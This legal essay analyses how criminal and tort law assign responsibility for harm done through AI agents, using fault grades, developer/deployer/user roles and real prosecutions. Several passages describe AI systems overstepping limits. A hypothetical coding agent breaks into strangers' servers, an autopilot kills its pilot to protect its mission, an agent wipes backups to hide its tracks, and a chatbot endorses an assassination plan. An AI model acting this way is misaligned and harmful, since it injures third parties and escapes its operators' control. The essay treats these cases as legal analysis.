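# Intent, Recklessness, Negligence and Supervision: Dividing Responsibility for Harm Done Through AI Agents

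## Grades of fault and the people behind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps it chooses itself, with little human direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that is asked for a holiday and then picks a destination, looks for a hotel, buys the flights and saves the boarding passes. Such an agent is semi-autonomous because it chooses the means, while a human sets the task, can monitor the work or can stop it. If one of the steps harms somebody, because the agent drains a bank account or breaks into a computer, a court may have to decide who is responsible. The candidates are the company that trained the model, the firm that deployed it and the person who gave the instruction, and some writers add the model itself.

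Courts have long divided responsibility among people by looking at what each had in mind and how much power each had over whoever did the harm. Lawyers developed both tests for cases in which a person chose to do the harmful thing, but there may be no such person when an AI agent is involved.

### Four grades of fault, and liability without any

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, calls these the *actus reus* and the *mens rea*. Someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure has committed no wrongful act, because the movement was involuntary. If they walk off with a stranger's umbrella believing it is their own, they have acted but lack the state of mind for theft. A failure to act can also count as a wrongful act if the person had a legal duty to act.

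The *Model Penal Code* contains the clearest ranking of guilty states of mind. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Older statutes punished people who acted "maliciously" or "wickedly", but Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out that these words have no fixed meaning. Section 2.02 of the Code replaced them with four terms, ranked from most to least blameworthy.

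A person acts *purposely* when the result is their "conscious object". A man who throws a brick through his neighbour's window because he wants to break it acts purposely.

A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is "practically certain", whether they want it or not. A builder who starts a jackhammer at dawn knows he will wake the neighbours, though he doesn't want to. One act can fall under both grades. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, gives the example of Wilma, who blows up an airliner to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

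A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming, is reckless even if he hopes the road is clear. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient also knowingly runs a substantial risk, but is not considered reckless because the risk is justified. The disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

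A person acts *negligently* when they should have been aware of such a risk and were not. An example is someone who piles oily rags against a boiler and never considers that they might catch fire. The risk may be as large as the reckless driver's, and under the *Model Penal Code* the failure to notice it must again be a gross deviation, this time from the care a reasonable person would take. The two grades differ in whether the person was aware of the risk.

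Two further rules in section 2.02 affect AI cases. Proof of a higher grade of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who has charged recklessness can win by proving knowledge. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind for an element of a crime, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Negligence is therefore enough for a conviction only where the legislature has said so. English judges use broadly similar grades, but take them from case law and individual statutes because England has no criminal code of this kind.

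Strict liability sits below all four grades and requires no proof of intent, recklessness or negligence. In many places, a driver is guilty of speeding even if the speedometer read low. Section 2.05 of the Code, which calls this "absolute" liability, confines it to petty violations and to offences outside the Code for which legislators plainly intended it. Strict liability applies more widely in civil cases. In most American states, a firm that blasts rock must pay for the cracks it causes in neighbours' walls, however carefully it worked.

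### Crime, tort and answering for somebody else

The same event can lead to both a prosecution and a claim in tort, the branch of civil law that covers wrongs such as careless injury and trespass. In a prosecution, the state seeks to condemn and punish. According to Just Security, because the penalties include prison, society mostly reserves them for people who broke the law deliberately, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In tort, the injured person sues, usually for money, and needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Tort law is mainly meant to compensate, though the prospect of paying also gives people a reason to take care.

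Negligence is also easier to prove in tort, which requires only an ordinary lapse from reasonable care, while a criminal court applying the Code would require a gross one. A company can therefore owe millions for a harm even if no prosecutor could convict it, so showing that nobody is criminally guilty of what an agent did tells us very little about who should pay.

Liability is direct when a person's own conduct meets the legal test, and vicarious when a person is responsible for someone else's wrong because of their relationship to the wrongdoer. The standard example is an employer, who is liable if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised him faultlessly. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a 2026 briefing on AI agents, describes the rule as covering acts within the scope of the agent's authority or employment. An employer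 can be vicariously liable without knowing anything about the wrong, unlike an accomplice, who must have meant the crime to succeed.

### Developer, deployer and user

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three human parties behind an agent. Most later writing uses some version of this scheme.

The *developer* trains the model or substantially modifies it. It decides what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and it sees the training process and its own test results. It can retrain the model, hold back its release or add safeguards. How much it sees after release depends on how it releases the model. Just Security distinguishes companies that only create a model from those that also host it for customers, because a host can see how people use the model and can still control it. A developer that publishes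 its model for anyone to download gives up most of this visibility and control.

The *deployer* puts the model to use. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and sets its permissions. It often knows more than the developer about the business in which the agent operates. It can also keep logs and require human approval before the agent does anything with serious consequences.

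The *user* gives the agent its task. The user sees little of the agent's inner workings but knows what the task is for, and may be the only person watching while the agent runs. The user can also interrupt the agent or decline to delegate the task.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate how the roles interact with a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let a system with a reputation for mistakes make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can blame the others, and the loss may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented it.

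The roles also overlap. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is both developer and deployer, and a firm that retrains somebody else's model on its own data becomes a developer too. Responsibility may shift with the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of the responsibility, while the company behind a consumer app that promises personal diagnoses should perhaps bear more.

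### The responsibility gap

If an AI agent were a person, a court could treat it as the wrongdoer and then consider who employed it, helped it or failed to supervise it. But an AI system is not a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can hold rights and duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission traces many of the legal problems of AI partly to this lack of legal personality. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an "act" is a bodily movement, and a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. The command an agent uses to break into a server is therefore no one's criminal act, whether or not models have mental states. The human acts all come earlier, when people release the model, connect it to the internet and type a request. They may do all of this without anyone choosing the break-in.

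Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine's conduct causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel, whose 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* starts from the premise that blame is just only where a person had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, someone always has that control. The operator can learn from the manual how the device will behave, so the operator is responsible for what happens when it behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

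A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did not command the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

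Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who could be charged with the war crime. The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the army that the machine could pick wrong targets. The more the weapon decides for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Sparrow holds that the machine could be punished only if it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to bear the guilt themselves. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons of this kind.

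Recent writers have extended the argument to AI agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer cannot predict what an agent will do, and neither can the user who prompted it, because the agent may depart from the prompt through error, misaligned goals or instructions inserted by an outsider. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports case studies of agents at work, adds that responsibility becomes even more diffuse when agents trigger one another's actions.

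The main reply is that blame can attach to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no real control when he crashes, but he had it when he got into the car. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) applies this to machines. Some harms are plain accidents, for which no blame is due and so none is missing. In the remaining cases the blame is indirect and belongs to people who made the machine's conduct possible. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) lists designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be no reason to do what is impossible. This argument settles little beyond how to use the word "gap", and it leaves the owner of a wrecked server no better off.

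The point about earlier decisions is much stronger, and Matthias partly concedes it. In one footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter. In another he considers whether knowing the failure rate would help, and answers that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But neither recklessness nor negligence requires predicting a particular accident. The driver on the blind bend knows only that a car might be coming, and the law holds him at fault for taking that chance. Even Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gives the order is responsible for the shells that go astray. His harder cases depend on a machine that makes choices in some fuller sense.

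The reply leaves two questions open. The first is who is responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, otherwise rejects the responsibility gap but accepts that one may remain in such cases. The second is who made the blameworthy decision. The chapter compares using an autonomous machine to driving with epilepsy, where the driver cannot prevent a seizure but chose to drive knowing that one might happen. By that reasoning, the most obvious person to blame is the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp start from almost the same analogy but focus on the people who built and approved the machine.

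Ordinary people seem inclined to blame developers too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the developer causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the leading cause. Adding a developer to the scenario lowered their ratings of the human user but hardly changed their view of the AI. They judged a developer that had ignored its evaluation results for profit about the same as one that had never run the evaluations. A lawyer would want to separate those cases, because the first developer may have been reckless and the second perhaps only negligent.

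A gap in blame does not have to mean a gap in compensation. Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but strict and vicarious liability exist to make someone pay even when that person, or everyone, is free of fault. Baker McKenzie describes a California statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that tort law needs only targeted refinements for AI agents.

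### An example with numbers

The doctrines are easier to compare through an invented case, though the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that the danger is real. Company A builds a coding agent. Firm B deploys it, sets its permissions and offers it to customers. One customer, C, tells it to do an ordinary programming job that doesn't require access to anyone else's computers. While doing the job, the agent enters a stranger's server without permission.

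This happens in 1 run in 50,000. At 200,000 runs a year, the agent enters an average of four servers a year. The average loss is $500,000 per break-in, so the yearly damage is about $2 million. Nobody at A or B wanted any of the break-ins, and C did not ask for one. The story leaves open how much each of them knew about the rate and what it would have cost them to lower it.

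## When a person intends or knows what the AI will do

In the invented case, customer C asked the coding agent for ordinary programming work. Suppose instead that C tells it to break into a rival's server and copy the price list. C now intends the break-in, and most of the difficulty disappears, because courts have long convicted people who get others to carry out their crimes.

### Using a blameless actor

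In 1840 an Englishwoman, Catherine Michael, gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder. The nurse didn't know the bottle held poison, the boy was too young to be guilty of a crime, and it made no difference that the poison reached the baby in a way Michael hadn't planned.

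Lawyers call this rule innocent agency. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a person who has the state of mind a crime requires is guilty of it if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the criminal act. The law treats him as having committed the crime himself.

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, applied the rule to machines in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In his model, "perpetration via another", the AI system takes the place of the five-year-old. The criminal may be a programmer who writes a factory robot's software so that it burns the factory down at night, or an owner who orders a household robot to attack anyone who comes in. The Code's wording covers only innocent *persons*, and an AI agent isn't one. But C is still unlikely to escape conviction, because a court can treat the agent as a tool, like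 a crowbar or a trained dog, and convict C of the break-in directly.

An agent picks its own methods, so C may not know which password it will guess or which software flaw it will use. C can still intend the break-in, just as Michael intended the killing without knowing who would give the dose. Intent is harder to prove when the order is vague. If C asks only for the rival's price list by tonight, a prosecutor would have to prove that C meant the agent to break in if necessary. A jury might well believe that if C knew the rival kept the list secret, but probably wouldn't if the rival sends it to anyone who asks.

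An AI agent can also use people to carry out a task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire humans for errands. One agent posted a listing for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30. If the errand were to deliver a stolen laptop, a courier who didn't know about the theft would be innocent, and the user who ordered it would be responsible for the courier's act too. A courier who realised the laptop was stolen could also be guilty.

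Innocent agency combines one person's guilty mind with an act by someone or something else, so a prosecutor can't use it when nobody had a guilty mind. Hallevy accepts that perpetration via another doesn't fit a system that commits an offence because of its own accumulated experience, when nobody designed or ordered it to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a user who sets a lawful goal and an agent that commits a crime while pursuing it. C's original request for programming work is the same kind of case.

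### When the agent picks a crime nobody asked for

For these cases, Hallevy uses the doctrine of natural and probable consequences, from the American law of accomplices. If a lookout helps with a burglary and his partner beats up the householder, the lookout may also be guilty of the assault if it was a foreseeable result of the burglary. Hallevy imagines an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back from a storm, the system treats him as a threat and kills him. The programmers did not intend anyone to die, but Hallevy would ask whether a reasonable programmer should have foreseen the killing.

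If the humans hadn't planned any crime, Hallevy would convict them only of an offence for which negligence is enough, such as negligent homicide. If they had sent the machine to commit one crime and it committed another in the process, he would hold them guilty of the second crime as though they had intended it.

But this doctrine punishes people as if they intended a harm when only negligence has been proved. Suppose C orders the theft of the price list, and the agent also wipes the rival's backups to cover its tracks. C never thought about the backups, but a jury could convict C of deliberately destroying data if it finds that C should have thought about them. The Model Penal Code omits the doctrine, and California's legislature abolished it for murder in 2018. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that even actually foreseeing a partner's further crime is only evidence of intent.

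Hallevy's position has some merit, since a person who sends an agent out to steal has already done wrong and shouldn't be able to disown whatever else it does. But even without the doctrine, a prosecutor can charge C with the theft and, if C saw the danger to the backups, with reckless damage. The doctrine would also be harsher for users of AI agents than it was for burglars, because every published report of an agent misbehaving makes similar incidents more foreseeable. The range of intentional crimes for which a user can be convicted would therefore grow each year, whatever the user intended.

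None of this applies to A, B or C in the original story, since they planned no crime. At most they were negligent, and few crimes under the Code can be based on negligence.

### Practical certainty and deliberate ignorance

A prosecutor who can't show that anyone wanted the break-in may still be able to show that someone knew about it. Just Security notes that most ordinary American criminal statutes require a defendant to have acted "knowingly", meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, except under certain regulatory statutes, such as those on export controls.

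Knowledge of a future result differs from knowledge of a present fact because nobody can strictly know what an agent will do next week. The Code therefore requires only awareness that the result is practically certain. If A's tests showed that the agent entered a stranger's server in every run and A released it anyway, A would count as knowing that the break-ins would happen, even if it regretted them.

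A company might try to avoid knowledge by not looking. The leading American case on this is *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings, and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. Although this was a civil patent case, the Court borrowed the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law and reduced it to two requirements. A defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

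Suppose A's engineers notice odd network traffic in early trials. They would be wilfully blind if they strongly suspected that the agent was getting into other people's machines and cancelled the log review so that nobody could confirm it, but not if they had never thought of the possibility or if the review was simply late.

Even so, wilful blindness is of limited help to the prosecutor. A avoided learning how often the agent breaks in, so A is treated as knowing that rate, which is 1 run in 50,000. This puts A in the same position as a careful company that finished the review and learned the rate. Whether such a company knows that its agent will break into a server is still unsettled.

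### Four expected break-ins a year

The four break-ins a year are only an average. If the 200,000 runs are independent of one another, the chance of a year with none at all is

(1 − 1/50,000)^200,000 ≈ e^−4 ≈ 0.018

so the chance of at least one is about 98%. Yet any particular run is 99.998% certain to be harmless.

A prosecutor would cite the 98% as practical certainty, while A's lawyer would cite the low probability of a break-in on the single run that went wrong. Both figures are correct, and whether A was practically certain depends on how much activity counts as a single act. The chance of a break-in is roughly 1% over one day, or about 550 runs, and 99.97% over two years. A's attitude to other people's servers is the same throughout, so it would be strange if choosing a longer period made A a knowing wrongdoer. C, who starts only one job, is far from practically certain.

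Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of criminal and tort law, argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that taking many separately acceptable risks does not by itself make someone as guilty as a person who knows that a particular act will hurt a particular person. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that some worker will die, however careful it is. We don't usually regard its managers as knowing killers, and often don't think they did anything wrong. We judge a driver very differently if he goes straight on, knowing that he will hit the man in front of him. Simons thinks the law is right to separate the two cases. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, would similarly limit knowledge that harm will occur to cases involving a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential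 victims in a localised area.

On this view, A knows only the odds of harm, which does not count as knowing the harm. That seems right for A, but the distinction can't rest entirely on whether the victim is identifiable. If a man poisons one bottle in a warehouse of 50,000 and ships them all, he is a murderer, even though each bottle is almost certainly safe and he has no idea who will drink the poisoned one. He differs from A in that he did one thing that was bound to hurt somebody and had no other use, whereas A ran a useful service in which each run carried a very small risk.

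The choice of grade also matters in practice because recklessness covers only *unjustifiable* risks, so the prosecutor has to address the agent's benefits and the cost of making it safer. Neither factor is part of the Code's definition of knowledge. If knowing the odds counted as knowing the harm, every hospital, railway and carmaker with good statistics would have to rely on a separate defence of justification, and companies would have a reason to stop collecting such statistics. It makes more sense to ask whether A was justified in running a risk that it had measured.

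Purpose, by contrast, requires no minimum probability. If an employee at A left the flaw in because he wanted strangers' servers broken into, he would have acted with purpose even if the odds of a break-in were 1 in 50,000.

### Whose knowledge counts for a program

Companies A and B employ many people, and the agent acts when none of them is watching. A Singapore case addressed a simpler version of that problem. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's market data. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such a situation, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

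In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine's defence was mistake. A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they were made, so the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had not written it believing that it would trade with people who were mistaken about the price, so Quoine lost on this point. Jonathan Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

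*Quoine* is a contract case and does not bind criminal courts. The majority's approach also suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because its programmer chose the fallback price. By contrast, nobody at A wrote code telling the agent to enter a server. A court following *Quoine* would have to ask what the people who tested the model at A and those who set its permissions at B knew, and it would mostly find that they knew how often the model did such things. Mance's approach would help the server's owner more if B had been reading its logs, since B could hardly claim innocence if it saw the first break-in and left the agent running.

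### The Alien Chat prosecution

Chinese courts have already sent people to prison for what a model produced in conversations with users of Alien Chat, their AI companion app. The defendants were deployers, because they connected an overseas model to their app and wrote its standing instructions. Newspapers call them developers, but they did not train a model. Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, reported that the app had 116,000 users by April 2024 and had taken in 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

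In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two people of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, and 3,618 of those chats (29%) contained obscene material. The defendants can't have known about most of these chats individually. The court inferred what they wanted from the standing instructions, which they had repeatedly rewritten. In one line, they told the model that "explicit sexual content" was to be expected.

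The defence was about intent. A lawyer for one defendant, Zhou Xiaoyang, said that his client had only wanted a livelier companion, that foreign models of the time tended to produce pornography anyway, and that users had steered the chats. According to Cao, the court answered the first two points by finding that the model would not have kept producing such material without the repeated edits, and that the edits served to make sexual conversations run more smoothly. The court also found that the defendants, as industry insiders, knew of the 2023 rules on generative AI and skipped the safety assessments those rules required.

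The appeal ended on 3 December 2026. Zhou told the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报, *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026) that the appeal court had changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. The new wording is hard to reconcile with the defence's argument that private chats never reached the public.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, raised a better objection. He told The Beijing News that the defendants had at most helped users to generate pornography, and that it was questionable to punish helpers when nobody had charged the users with a crime. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, considered the same argument in another case. Six people had stripped the safeguards from a model and made users pay for its images. The model produced more than 370,000 still images, and of 12,500 sampled at random, over 9,000 were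 found to be obscene. According to the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court answered that the users picked characters and typed commands only within a framework that the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. The court therefore treated all six as makers of the images and imposed sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

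That reasoning is convincing against people who removed a model's safeguards in order to sell what the safeguards blocked. It is close to innocent agency, with the model as the blameless actor. It would be much less convincing against a company that kept its safeguards on but whose users got around them.

### Helping somebody else's crime

When a user commits a crime with an AI system's help, the company behind the system could be charged with complicity. Even slight help can be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an English appeal, *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the judges thought it enough for a man to reply "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill his wife. A chatbot's replies can easily meet that standard. Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the royal grounds, where he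 was carrying a crossbow.

The requirement for state of mind is much more demanding. An accomplice has to intend to help the crime, and Just Security shows how strictly American courts apply this to companies. Managers of the website Backpage went to prison after staff edited prostitution advertisements to get them past the site's own rules and coached advertisers on wording. According to prosecutors, FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it served those pharmacies as it served its other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

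Florida is testing these limits with a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which Attorney General James Uthmeier opened on 21 April 2026. It concerns a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people. Uthmeier's office alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to ask about guns, ammunition, and when and where the campus would be crowded. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The same release cites the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the perpetrator.

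The comparison with a person leaves out intent, which is the hardest element to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, so a human who answered Ikner's questions without guessing his plan would not be guilty of murder. The state would also have to charge OpenAI, not ChatGPT. In the Backpage case, the closely tailored help was good evidence of intent because employees had tailored it. A chatbot tailors every answer automatically, so a detailed answer proves little about what anyone at the company wanted. The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police. Those documents could show that the company knew of a danger and handled it badly, but that would not prove it intended the killings.

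The investigation was still open in September 2026, and no charge against OpenAI had been reported. Uthmeier had widened the investigation to cover a man accused of killing two doctoral students at another Florida university. Ikner's trial will not begin before June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

The civil cases are further along. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. A federal judge returned that suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A woman has also sued OpenAI in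 federal court over the shooting. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Uthmeier seems to see the gap in existing law, because he proposed a new law on 8 September. Companies that own, control or distribute an AI product would face criminal penalties if it "participates" in a crime. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida. The test is "practical control" over design, training, deployment or safety settings, which could cover both A and B. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that his office released no full bill and did not specify what a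 company would have to know or intend. Lawmakers won't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

That omission matters because the law's reach depends on what prosecutors must prove about the company's state of mind. If they had to prove intent, the law would add little to complicity. With no such requirement at all, OpenAI could be guilty of a crime because one user among hundreds of millions misused its product in a way it had tried to prevent.

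### Texas and the requirement of intent

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage a person to harm themselves, harm others or commit a crime. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalties are civil, and range from $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed. A company also has a defence if somebody else used its system in the forbidden way.

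A company does not violate this statute if its chatbot helps a gunman because its safeguards are poor, however poor they are. A company that gave its chatbot standing instructions to urge users towards violence would be liable, and the instructions would be the obvious evidence, as such instructions were in Shanghai. The statute protects developers from punishment for harms they did not expect, but gives them no reason to look for risks. The prohibition on encouraging crime covers only systems that encourage people to commit crimes. If A's agent breaks into a stranger's server by itself, it encourages nobody, so the prohibition would not apply even if A had wanted the break-in.

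## When a person consciously runs the risk

The Texas statute requires intent, but company A's managers may simply have kept selling their coding agent while knowing that it entered about four strangers' servers a year. Recklessness fits those facts better. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor would still have to show that the risk they knew about was substantial and unjustifiable, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act.

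### The elements applied to company A

A court looks at what A knew when it released the agent, and again at each later point when A could have withdrawn it. If A's engineers first traced a break-in to the agent in March, A wasn't reckless in January but may have been by April. Somebody must also have understood what the facts meant, so having them in a log file isn't enough.

The Code doesn't define "substantial" as a number, and lawyers generally interpret it according to how bad the harm would be. Even a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm costs strangers an average of $10 for every job a customer runs if the average loss is $500,000. Unlike the test of practical certainty, this test gives much the same answer for one job as for a year's 200,000, because the expected damage and the benefit of the service both grow with the number of jobs.

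The requirement of a gross deviation keeps ordinary misjudgements out of the criminal courts. If A saw the March break-in and restricted the agent's network access within a week but overlooked one route, A made a mistake but probably didn't commit a crime. If A filed the report and did nothing until the autumn, a prosecutor would have a much better case.

Even then, the prosecutor must find a crime that requires only recklessness. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes reckless damage only if someone accessed the computer intentionally, and nobody at A did. A prosecution for recklessness is therefore more likely if an agent kills or injures someone, or destroys property, than if it reads a stranger's files.

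### Risks that the defendant never noticed

Two English boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, the fire spread to the shop and caused £1 million of damage, and everyone accepted that neither boy had appreciated the risk. The trial judge followed *R v Caldwell* (1981), under which a person could be reckless about an obvious risk without having thought about it, and the jury convicted the boys.

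In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, overruled *Caldwell*. According to the Law Gazette's summary in *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought it neither moral nor just to convict a defendant, least of all a child, for missing a danger that someone else would have seen. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he was aware of a risk that it would occur and it was unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

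Like the Code's test, this one requires actual awareness of the risk, but it is otherwise easier for the prosecution to meet. The risk doesn't have to be substantial, and the conduct doesn't have to be a gross deviation. In England, A's 1 in 50,000 risk would count if A knew about it and had no good reason to run it.

Civil courts often find recklessness even when the defendant merely should have seen the risk. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court said that civil law generally treats people as reckless if they ignore a high risk that they know about or that is so obvious they should. English judges were once troubled that the criminal test might be the harsher one. *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, an article from the *Caldwell* years, recalls an appeal judge's remark that it would be strange if "reckless" were harsher on an accused person than on a defendant in tort.

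Gross negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk either, only a very bad failure of care. In 1994 the House of Lords upheld the manslaughter conviction of an anaesthetist, John Adomako, who had not noticed for several minutes that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose. Gross negligence manslaughter requires an obvious and serious risk of death. It might cover a developer who never considered that a medical agent could make dosing errors, but it wouldn't cover A.

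American juries can also award punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter. In many states the plaintiff must prove something close to conscious disregard of others' safety. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in low-speed rear-end collisions, and that a fix would cost a few dollars a car. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a badly burned teenager. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge reduced. A year earlier, an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto fire.

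### How specific the awareness has to be

A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that A foresaw the entry into one particular server. But knowing that models sometimes misbehave isn't enough, because everyone who trains them knows that, and every developer would then count as aware of every harm.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Johnson v. State* (2010) takes a position between these extremes. Frank Johnson's partner starved their baby daughter, who weighed 7.7 pounds when she died just before her first birthday. The jury found that she died because her mother dropped her on her head, and it convicted Johnson of manslaughter for failing to protect her. He argued that even if he knew about the starvation, he had no reason to expect the assault. The court held that a defendant need not foresee the specific way the victim dies. It is enough that the general type of harm was foreseeable, that the actual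 harm fell within the risk the defendant ran, and that it was not too remote or accidental. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not expressly considered remoteness.

In A's case, the general type of harm is unauthorised entry into other people's computers. If tests showed that the agent guesses passwords when it gets stuck, it would be no defence for A that the agent exploited a software flaw this time. Tests showing that the agent invents citations would be irrelevant, because that is a different type of harm.

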